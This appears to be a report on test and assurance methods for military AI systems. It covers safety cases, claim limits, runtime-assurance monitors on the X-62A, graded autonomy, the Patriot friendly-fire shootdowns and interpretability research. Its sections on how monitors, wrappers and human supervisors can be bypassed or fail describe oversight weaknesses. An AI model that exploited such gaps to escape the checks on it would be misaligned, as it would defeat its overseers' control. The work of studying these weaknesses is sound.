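People who build a case for a system tend to look for reasons to approve it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because the type had been flying for over thirty years. They had treated the case as a paperwork exercise and missed fire hazards that a careful search would have found.

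*Assurance 2.0* acknowledges the problem and makes the search for defeaters a documented part of the case. It also proposes countercases, in which someone argues for the opposite of the top claim. A countercase for the drone could be that it may mislabel every vehicle under netting, that the trials included no such vehicles, and that an enemy who learned of the weakness would use netting everywhere. This takes a few minutes to write and is more useful to a commander than the contractor's sentence. Dstl tells testers that if they have found no negative evidence at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

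Such rules work only if somebody wants to find the faults. A team under pressure to finish can record many trivial doubts and dismiss them all. Littlewood and colleagues therefore value independent assessment, particularly for software, where much depends on expert judgement and an assessor may find it hard to resist pressure.

A different dispute concerns methods that calculate how confident an official should be in the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used theories that separate disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found no empirical assessment for ten of them. The inventors had usually worked through one example and noted that the answer looked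 plausible. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then looked for similar inputs that gave an implausible answer. They found such inputs for nine methods, and they had not reproduced the examples for two of the other three.

Such a method can go wrong. Suppose a team rates its confidence in a program as the average of its confidence in the specification and in the proof that the program meets the specification. If the proof is perfect but the specification is certainly wrong, the average is 50%. The team's confidence should be close to zero, because the proof only shows that the program meets a wrong specification.

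Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend these methods as part of the basis for fielding decisions until they have been validated further. Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 with a new method and abandoned two of their own formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in each smaller claim, and the other added up the doubts. With ten independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying gives 60% confidence in the top claim and adding the doubts gives 50%. Both formulas therefore give very low confidence for almost any large case, whatever its quality.

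The new method takes into account why a step in the argument has several claims beneath it. In some steps, each claim covers a different set of circumstances. In others, two claims support the same conclusion in different ways. Suppose testing and a separate analysis of the design each give 90% confidence that a program is free of a certain fault. Multiplying these figures gives 81%, so adding the second piece of evidence wrongly lowers confidence. If either piece is enough alone, the chance that at least one is sound is no lower than 90%, and it is 99% if they are independent.

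Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is progress, but surviving known counterexamples is a weaker test than the controlled experiments or historical studies Graydon and Holloway had asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby present the number as an additional tool for assessors to use only after they have checked the logic and pursued the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supports this modest role. It found numerical confidence difficult to establish, although estimating it led to improvements in the case.

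An assurance statement should therefore report the test results separately from the team's confidence in the assumptions behind them. The 1% ceiling and its 95% confidence level come from the trials and depend on those assumptions, while the team's confidence in the assumptions is a matter of judgement. If experts are only 80% sure that the profile matches the valley, the reader should not be 95% sure of the ceiling. Adding the 5% and 20% doubts gives 25%, which leaves about 75% confidence overall. This is only a rough guide, because a statistical confidence level is not strictly a degree of belief, but it keeps an official from overlooking doubts about the assumptions behind a well-tested claim.

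### Claim limits

The approaches described so far let developers claim whatever they can support. A regulator can also set a claim limit, which caps the reliability anyone may claim for a type of system, however persuasive the argument. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has such caps for the computers that protect nuclear plants. It measures their reliability by the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as by shutting down a reactor.

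ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure. Unless the operator provides a sufficiently robust justification, the guide recommends claiming a probability no lower than about 0.3, so the plant's other safety measures have to allow for a computer that fails on about three demands in ten.

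To claim anything between those figures, an operator needs two kinds of evidence. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers followed good standards at every step and tested every function. The second, independent confidence-building, comes from people outside the supplier who examine the finished system using different methods. If they find many faults, the evidence of production excellence is also in doubt. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but wants the case for the software to rest mainly on other methods. The failure probabilities should normally be conservative estimates with 95–99% confidence.

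The caps grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. A minister told Parliament in 1989 that the reactor would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to protect against the less unlikely ones (Hansard, 1989). In 1991 another minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

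Littlewood and colleagues report that the plant needed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from the computer-based system and 1 in 10,000 from the hard-wired one. The inspectorate had judged in 1991 that software could reach about 1 in 10,000 if it met every part of a demanding special procedure, and that nobody could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000. The requirement for the computer was therefore ten times less strict than the 1 in 10,000 limit. This margin was deliberate, because the inspectorate wanted the demonstration to aim higher than the plant's minimum need in case the evidence was weaker than it looked.

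The primary system had four channels running identical software, so a single programming fault could disable all four. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the allowance for such common failures, rather than the rate of random breakdowns, limited the reliability that engineers could claim. A second computer with different software would not have helped much. As a rule of thumb, Littlewood and colleagues credit software diversity with little more than a tenfold improvement, because separate teams can make related mistakes. Engineers can claim a larger improvement from a very simple hard-wired system, since they can have some confidence that it is free of certain design faults.

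The cap is also close to the limit of practical testing. Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Each test of the Sizewell B system took about five minutes on its test equipment, so the first series would take about 16 days of continuous running and the second about 160 days. A series for 1 in 100,000 would take over four years.

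Caps can also distort a plant's overall risk calculation. Most figures in the calculation are best estimates, so a deliberately pessimistic figure for software can make software look like the plant's main danger. According to an ONR research report on such calculations, the lack of guidance on realistic software figures is a source of inconsistency and confusion. Engineers who trusted the distorted result could spend money on the wrong part of the plant.

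### Could defence adopt claim limits?

A cap would limit what a programme office could gain by inflating its starting belief in the drone, because the office could not claim more than a fixed figure, however strong that belief was. Designers would also learn early that software alone could not meet a demanding target, so they would have to add a different kind of safeguard.

A ministry should not simply copy the figure of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers understand the full set of demands on a reactor protection system and how often each occurs. No such profile exists for war, so a cap on the average error rate would mean less. The nuclear figure also depends on access to the design and the development process. The same report advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because they can be unpredictable and hard to validate. That advice dates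 from 1998, but a supplier who withheld its design would still struggle to provide the two bodies of evidence under ONR's current rules. Its product would then receive the default of 0.3.

Independent checking would also cost more than defence has usually paid. At Sizewell B, the purchaser's own evaluation took about as much effort as the development. Littlewood and colleagues found that the practice in British defence at the time was to leave the evidence to the vendor and limit independent assessment to perhaps a few per cent of the development budget. The consequences of refusal also differ, because delaying a reactor costs money, while troops who go without a useful drone may die. Dstl therefore warns against fielding systems too late as well as too soon.

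A defence cap could instead follow the nuclear cap's reasoning and be set near the limit of what testers can practically show. For a black box whose live trials cost $20,000 each, that might be a failure probability of 1%. ONR's rule on combining weak systems would also be worth adopting. An office might claim that the drone, a second program on the ground and an automatic map check each miss one error in ten, and multiply these to get one in a thousand. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of such calculations because software failures can have a common cause. It tells them to allow several low-grade systems a combined claim of about one in ten.

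The default figure may be the most useful part to borrow, because it raises the stated ceiling on errors when tests are missing. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in the drone's next theatre will appear in conditions that no trial covered, and the ceiling for the other 95% is 1%. With a default error rate of 0.3 for the untested conditions, the overall ceiling rises to about 2.5%. That is still too low where an enemy can choose the conditions, since the drone might mislabel every vehicle under netting. For those cases a ministry could assume failure every time, which raises the ceiling to about 6%. The supplier could then lower it only by paying for the missing trials, opening the design to inspection or accepting a narrower use.

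## Can limits on use make up for what was not tested?

A ministry that cannot afford the missing trials can narrow its claim to what the existing evidence covers. The drone with 300 clean trials has never labelled a vehicle in smoke, so the ministry forbids its use in smoke. The operational profile then excludes smoke, and the drone's unknown error rate there no longer affects the average. However, the troops have no drone on smoky days. A restriction can limit the conditions in which a system works, how close it may come to danger before a backup takes over, the tasks it may perform, or what it may do without a person's consent.

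### Operating limits

Operating limits confine a system to the places, weather and targets that its trials covered. The simplest is a geofence, a boundary on a map that a vehicle may not cross. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a study of how the Royal Navy could assure autonomous systems, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues compare operation within such limits to a driverless car on a racetrack. The car drives itself, but only in a defined environment, and a person can override it.

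Limits on use remove untested conditions but add no evidence about the tested ones. If the ministry restricts the drone to five of its ten kinds of terrain, only the 150 trials on those five still count. They support a ceiling of 2% on the error rate, compared with 1% for the 300 trials across all ten.

Limits also give less assurance if the ministry chooses them after seeing the test results. If the drone makes three mistakes, all in snow, the programme office might ban its use in snow and claim an error ceiling of 1.1% from the 270 clean trials elsewhere. But a drone that mislabels 1.1% of vehicles on every terrain has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on nine terrains named in advance, and an 18% chance if the office can choose which terrain to drop afterwards. The office therefore needs fresh trials on the remaining nine terrains.

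The main weakness of limits on use is that someone must detect when the system has left them. A drone can compare its satellite position with a map, unless an enemy jams or fakes the signal. Weather limits are harder to enforce, because haze can thicken halfway through a sortie. Limits on targets are the hardest. A rule against labelling vehicles under netting works only if something recognises the netting, and the drone's own camera software may fail to recognise it.

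Limits on use also require a plan for what happens when the system reaches one. Spayne and colleagues interviewed developers of autonomous ships and cars who had assumed their vehicles would need no manual control. The developers had often left out the controls and displays a person would need, and then had to refit the vehicles or abandon the trials.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance surrounds the main system with a simpler, separately verified monitor that can take control. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper", which means the same measurements always produce the same response.

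To keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, the monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude many times a second. Each time, it calculates whether the backup could still pull up in time if the AI kept control for one more step. If so, the AI keeps flying; otherwise, the backup takes control immediately.

The calculation needs only basic physics. An aircraft descending at 100 metres a second, with a backup that takes one second to respond and then accelerates upwards at 40 metres per second squared, loses 100 metres before the pull-up and 125 metres during it. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at 225 metres above the ground, plus a margin. At twice the rate of descent, it must switch at 700 metres, plus a margin. The calculation doesn't depend on why the AI is diving, so the method works for a black box.

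The chance of a crash is the chance that the AI brings the aircraft to the boundary, multiplied by the chance that the monitor and backup then fail. If the AI does this on one sortie in 100 and the safeguard fails in one of every 10,000 of those cases, the aircraft crashes on one sortie in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million sorties without a crash, whereas demonstrating the safeguard's failure rate takes about 30,000 successful handovers. Engineers can run these handovers in a simulator because they understand the physics. The tests must include the odd positions that this AI gets into and allow for shared faults, such as a broken altimeter that could give false readings to both the AI and the monitor.

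Target selection is much harder to monitor than ground avoidance. Instruments can measure height but not whether a truck is military. A monitor that could identify military trucks would itself be a classifier, and testers would have to ask how it decides. Ground avoidance also has a reliable safe action, which is to climb. For a weapon, the safe action is often to hold fire, but that can lead to deaths when the target is about to attack.

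A monitor can still enforce the parts of a targeting rule that it can measure, such as whether a vehicle is inside a permitted area or far enough from a listed hospital. A civilian lorry inside the area and far from any hospital would pass both checks. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, describe a "policy guard" of this kind from the British defence company QinetiQ. It applies fixed rules about airspace, engagement and mission phase to decide which functions the AI may use. They suggest that officials could accredit the guard and so might not need to test the AI itself as rigorously. The guard was a research product in 2019, and they acknowledged that it would not be sufficient on its own.

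The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. It warns that the runtime assurance wrapper adds complexity, uses computing power and must itself be verified. But the Department claims too much when it writes that runtime assurance ensures ethical deployment, since the wrapper can prevent only harms that somebody has defined in measurable terms. The Department also suggests that the monitor may use machine learning to spot anomalies. A learned monitor may detect more, but testers would then have to explain how a second black box makes its decisions.

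### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. In December 2022, AI agents began flying it under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Earlier agents had beaten human pilots in all five of their simulated F-16 fights. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), nobody had trained those agents to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet.

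The aircraft already had a safety system, which engineers had proven in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every flight test of the AI had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

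Engineers kept changing the AI but did not change the trips. They updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports more than 100,000 changed lines of code over 21 test flights. For claims about the AI's own reliability, each change would have meant restarting the count of trials from zero. The evidence for the trips still applied, because they depend on the aircraft's limits and not on how the AI decides.

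In September 2023 the AI flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That does not show how often the automatic trips took over. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

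The flights are good evidence that a wrapper can make it safe to test an unproven AI in the air, but much weaker evidence about the AI itself. Even 21 flawless flights, drawn at random and all with the same software, would support an upper limit of only 13% on the chance of a fault per flight. DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the first flights had differed in some ways from the simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programme manager declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified. The AI also did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy. DARPA continued the flights in 2024 (DARPA, *ACE*).

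### Graded autonomy

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot neurosurgeon, because an error of millimetres in the simulated physics could decide whether a patient lives. Hospitals face the same problem with human trainees. They let a new resident do the safest tasks under supervision, ask what the resident would do in harder cases, and let the resident do more as the answers prove sound.

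Porter and colleagues propose the same for machines and call it graded autonomy. Testers might first certify an autonomous fighter only for reconnaissance. While it flies those missions, it records what it would have done if it had also been allowed to make electronic attacks, such as jamming a radar. If evaluators find these "shadow" decisions good enough, the fighter may carry out such attacks with a person approving each one, and later with less supervision. The software for the riskier tasks must already be in its final form, and the fighter must record its decisions and the conditions in which it made them.

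The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach, task-based certification. Officials certify a system for particular tasks, add tasks as it matures, and withhold certification where there is too little evidence. The department also suggests plotting major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions over time to predict when a system will be ready. It cautions that most models used for such predictions ignore changes in the environment. That is a serious drawback here, because each time the system's permitted use is widened, it faces new situations.

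The zero-failure rule shows how many shadow decisions each permission needs. In the table, the ceilings are invented, the confidence level is 95%, and a squadron records 30 relevant decisions a day, all of them correct:

| Permission sought | Ceiling on wrong decisions | Decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose jamming, with a person approving each use | 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| Jam unless a person objects | 1% | 299 | 10 days |
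| Jam without supervision | 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 days |
| Fire missiles without supervision | 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.7 years |

Decisions about jamming do not count towards the last row, which requires a separate record of decisions about missiles. The times are also correct only if evaluators can tell whether every decision was right. If they can judge only a quarter of the decisions, the third row takes 400 days. The software must also stay the same throughout. A squadron that updates it every month collects only about 900 decisions per version, enough for a ceiling of 0.33%, so its software would never be permitted to jam without supervision.

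A long shadow record is weaker evidence than an equally long record of real actions. A decision that the fighter never carried out has no consequences to observe, so evaluators must judge it by opinion or by comparison with what a human pilot did. Where the fighter and the pilot disagree, the evaluators may never learn which was right.

The record also contains only situations that the fighter met while it was not attacking anything. Once the fighter jams a radar, the radar's operators may change frequency, move or shoot back, and the fighter must decide again in a situation that its own action created. Correct first decisions, however many, give no direct evidence about these later ones. Enemies may also behave differently towards an aircraft that they know can attack them.

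Shadow decisions can therefore justify the next supervised step, but evaluators should start a new count of real actions before they remove supervision. Porter and colleagues' order of steps allows for this, because a person approves the first real attacks.

The comparison with residents is also weak because an AI-controlled fighter's flawless record in reconnaissance may provide no evidence about its judgement in an attack. A senior surgeon who sees a resident close a wound carefully learns something about how that resident will approach a harder operation, because people resemble one another.

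Test ranges can apply the same gradual approach to the distance between aircraft. Figueiredo and colleagues propose flying an autonomous aircraft first alongside simulated crewed aircraft, then alongside real ones in separate airspace, and reducing the separation as confidence grows. If the autonomous aircraft leaves its area, the range ends its flight.

### Human supervision and the Patriot

Each of these measures relies on a person, whether to notice that the weather has changed, take the controls after a safety trip or approve an attack. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how supervision can fail. It has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

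On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure that the crew could not see.

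The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

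Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the Patriot's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and its pilot, Nathan White, died.

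An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, because the crews in both incidents had done what the army had trained them to do. According to a 2004 news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, White's father, an air force veteran, did not hold them responsible either.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which examined the Patriot's record for the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not this war. In 30 days there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement.

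Because of that ratio, a very low error rate can be dangerously misleading. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. An operator who learned only that the system wrongly attacks one friendly flight in 20,000 might trust it completely, even though nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake.

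The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, writing that people are very poor at staying alert over long periods and at keeping the broad awareness they need to intervene well. An army general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Operators' skills can also fade. An army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that operators had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

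Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The army has since taught operators to question the system's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire, but he reports that it has not substantially lengthened their training. His view and the Board's both have merit. More control helps when operators have time, practice and information from a source other than the machine. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of these, so an extra approval button would probably not have saved the aircraft.

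Human judgement is an imperfect backup even with less automation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) announced that friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes early reports that blame a Kuwaiti fighter, though CENTCOM's statement left the cause open.

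Testers should measure how well supervisors catch mistakes before counting supervision as a safeguard. A supervisor who misses at most 5% of the reconnaissance drone's mistakes would lower the ceiling on its rate of uncaught mistakes from 1% to 0.05%, with 90% confidence overall. But a drone with a 1% error rate makes only about three mistakes in 300 trials, which is too few to measure the supervisor's miss rate. Testers can plant mistakes instead. If a supervisor catches all 59 mistakes in a random set, testers can conclude that the miss rate is at most 5% for mistakes like those. The miss rate in actual use is probably higher, because people watch less closely when they see three mistakes in a month than when they see 59 in a day.

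### Monitoring after fielding

Spayne and colleagues propose that a new autonomous system should at first receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. The navy would monitor the system in service, compare its behaviour with expectations and use the results to update the risk assessment. The system would receive full accreditation after extensive safe use, and officials could withdraw accreditation at any time. Spayne and colleagues present the scheme as hypothetical and were still validating it through interviews.

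Monitoring can check the claim itself if someone finds out whether the system was right. If analysts score 1,000 of the drone's labels each week, an error rate at the 1% ceiling would produce about ten mistakes a week. An alarm set to sound at 21 mistakes in a week has less than a one in ten chance of a false alarm in a year. If new camouflage raises the error rate to 3%, the alarm has a 96% chance of sounding in the first full week. But if analysts can score only 20 labels a week, they need almost a year to collect the same evidence, and the war may have changed again by then.

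Analysts can get an earlier warning by watching for changes in the conditions, which they can see without knowing the correct labels. If no condition becomes more than twice as common as in the operational profile, the average failure probability can at most double. A ministry that can tolerate 2% mistakes could therefore order a retest of a drone with a 1% ceiling as soon as any recorded condition exceeds twice its original share. This check covers only recorded conditions, so analysts also need intelligence about camouflage and other tricks that the drone may not notice. More frequent human overrides or handovers to the backup should also prompt an investigation.

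Any change to the system should trigger a retest too, even if it seems to affect only one part. Porter and colleagues warn that a new module can disrupt functions that worked before, and they see no way to recheck everything robustly, cheaply and quickly. They recommend basing the amount of retesting on the risk and on how fragile the system's behaviour is. Testers could measure fragility before fielding by swapping a sensor and recording how much performance falls and how much retraining restores it. Figueiredo and colleagues would add regular requalification.

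A ministry also has to plan what troops will use if it withdraws permission to use a system. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first, so in Hawley's view the order made the Patriot unusable in combat. The units did not fire again in that campaign, and fortunately Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept.

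## Can the missing decision model be recovered?

Limits on use are only a way to work around a missing decision model. Testers can also try to recover the model by experimenting on the system, examining its internals or getting the developer to disclose the design.

An explanation of how a system decides helps testers only if it lets them predict what the system will do in cases they have not tried. Researchers call this simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits DARPA's explainable AI programme with formalising it as a user's ability to predict a system's behaviour from its explanation. *ConSim* (2025) scores it as the share of a system's outputs for new inputs that a person predicts correctly. The person first reads a description of the task, with any general explanation of the system, and studies examples of its outputs.

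The score means little without a comparison. If the reconnaissance drone is right 99% of the time, anyone who can recognise a military truck will predict its labels almost perfectly without any explanation. Testers should include many pictures that the drone gets wrong, and compare people who saw the explanation with people who did not. The same control is needed when a language model makes the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the model can make them without using the explanation.

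### Mapping inputs to outputs

In the DARPA slides *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek defines model induction as experimenting with a system to infer an approximate account of how it decides. For the drone, testers could cover each patch of a picture in turn and record whether the label changes. If covering a vehicle's tracks changes the label from military to civilian, the tracks affect how the drone labels the vehicle.

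With a 10 × 10 grid, this takes 100 queries per picture, or 300,000 for 3,000 pictures. A computer that labels ten pictures a second would need just over eight hours. But covering one patch at a time misses cues that can substitute for each other. If either the tracks or the gun alone is enough to produce the label "military", covering just one of them doesn't change the label, so both appear irrelevant. Covering every pair of patches takes 4,950 queries per picture, and covering every group of three takes 161,700.

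Suitable pictures are harder to get than computing time. Porter and colleagues pointed out that model induction needs large quantities of valid, operationally relevant inputs, which developers and testers already compete for. They did not know whether testers could reuse training data, and expected that doing so would at least require a huge relabelling effort. The pictures should also come from the drone's own type of sensor, because neural networks can be sensitive to differences in format and resolution.

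DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Turek reports that its user studies had about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed help. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

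In the result closest to a test of prediction, radiologists saw examples that explained how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could predict the algorithm's output better than they could identify the condition. Turek gives no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, so the result does not show how much the examples helped.

Even a rough induced model can save money by revealing that a design is hopeless before live trials begin. Porter and colleagues report that the programme's researchers found strategies in game-playing AIs that would obviously fail outside the training conditions.

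### Do explanations predict behaviour?

Many explanation methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the network. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the network at all (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, also produced very similar pictures. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the checks.

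*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these checks depend on the task and the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Its 2018 failures therefore do not settle whether the method is useful. But passing shows only that a map responds to what the network has learned, and a tester might still be unable to predict anything from the map.

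Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. The proof covers any method that is linear and complete. A method is complete if the shares add up to the whole change in output from some baseline.

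A simple case shows why completeness does not help. Suppose the drone's score for "military" depends only on the contrast between the vehicle and the ground, and rises from 0 at no contrast to 1 at the present contrast. A complete method must give contrast a credit of 1, whether the score would stay high or collapse at slightly greater contrast. A tester can find out which would happen by increasing the contrast slightly and running the drone again. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that repeated runs of the model can outperform complex attribution methods, once the tester has defined the question. Their theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they always do, but the method itself gives a tester no assurance that it has worked in a given case.

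Research on the internal mechanisms of networks has produced better predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a language model with eight billion parameters, which in one task had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier researchers had worked out the steps the model uses, and the team could locate the internal signals that carry them. They copied such a signal from the model's run on a new question into its runs on old questions that it had answered correctly. If the old answers then changed as the known mechanism implied, the team predicted that the new answer was correct.

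The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When they changed the currency format in the price questions, their method scored 0.86 and the model's own confidence scored 0.63. A detector trained on internal activity without regard to the mechanism scored 0.96 on familiar questions but only 0.63 on the changed ones. Across ten kinds of change, the method of copying signals gave the best predictions in eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average.

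This is evidence that knowing a network's mechanism helps to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but somebody has to find the mechanism first. When the team added distracting text to exam questions from many subjects, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, the method scored 0.81 and the model's own confidence scored 0.77. The method also requires access to the network's internal values, and it works only on inputs that testers already have. For the drone, it might identify which of 3,000 pictures taken in snow have wrong labels, but it could not forecast the error rate in snow that nobody has photographed.

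### A partial model of radar recognition

Radar images of vehicles provide a test closer to the drone. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, on which networks score about 99%. Shaya blacked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, a network that saw only the background scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

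These experiments show what a network can learn from the images, but testers have to query a particular fielded network to find out what it has learned. Shaya cites an earlier study in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle did. Some of that drop may have come from the blank areas themselves, because the classifier was not trained on images that had them.

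*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had used Shapley values to measure the background's influence. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers the way Shapley values divide credit, so the masking experiments are firmer evidence.

A tester who knew that a network relied on the background would correctly predict that it would do worse in new places. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the kinds of scene used in training and 22.8% on new ones. A network trained and tested on the vehicle alone still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the tester would be wrong to predict that hiding the background would solve the problem. Reliance on the background therefore explains only about 8 points of the 74-point drop, although this may be an underestimate because the cut-outs left some ground around most vehicles.

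The radar's viewing angle also predicted accuracy only partially. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. But individual results at 15 degrees ranged from 37% to 73%. Testers could use this pattern to decide where to test next, but not to state an error rate for an untested angle.

### Building the system in stages

Developers can make a decision model easier to recover by dividing the system into modules that pass meaningful information to one another. Each module may still be a neural network. In Porter and colleagues' example of a vision system, the first module turns pixels into the endpoints of edges. The next builds corners from the edges, and others build shapes from the corners and group shapes that belong to the same object. A final module recognises the object from the arrangement of its shapes, while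 a separate one estimates its distance.

Because testers know what each module should receive and produce, they can feed it artificial inputs across the whole range. They then join modules into longer chains, working forwards from the first and backwards from the last. Testing each module alone is not enough, because a module that handles perfectly placed corners may fail on the slightly misplaced ones that the previous module supplies. Feedback between modules can also produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

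Porter and colleagues warn that errors pass from module to module and compound. If five modules in a row are each right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the system is right only about 95% of the time. To keep the system's failure probability below 1%, testers could aim for 0.2% in each module. For 95% confidence in all five together, the zero-failure rule then requires 2,301 failure-free trials per module, about 11,500 in total, compared with 299 for the whole system. Modular testing therefore saves money only if trials with artificial inputs are much cheaper than live trials. The artificial inputs must also match what the modules will receive in use.

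The greater benefit is that testers can see where a decision went wrong. Sparrow and colleagues cite two incidents in which a Tesla on autopilot drove into a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. The crash alone does not show whether the car failed to detect the engine, misjudged what it was or chose the wrong response, but records of the information passed between the stages could. With such records, the drone's testers could ask whether the drone finds a truck's edges correctly in snow, which is a narrower question than whether it will label the truck correctly.

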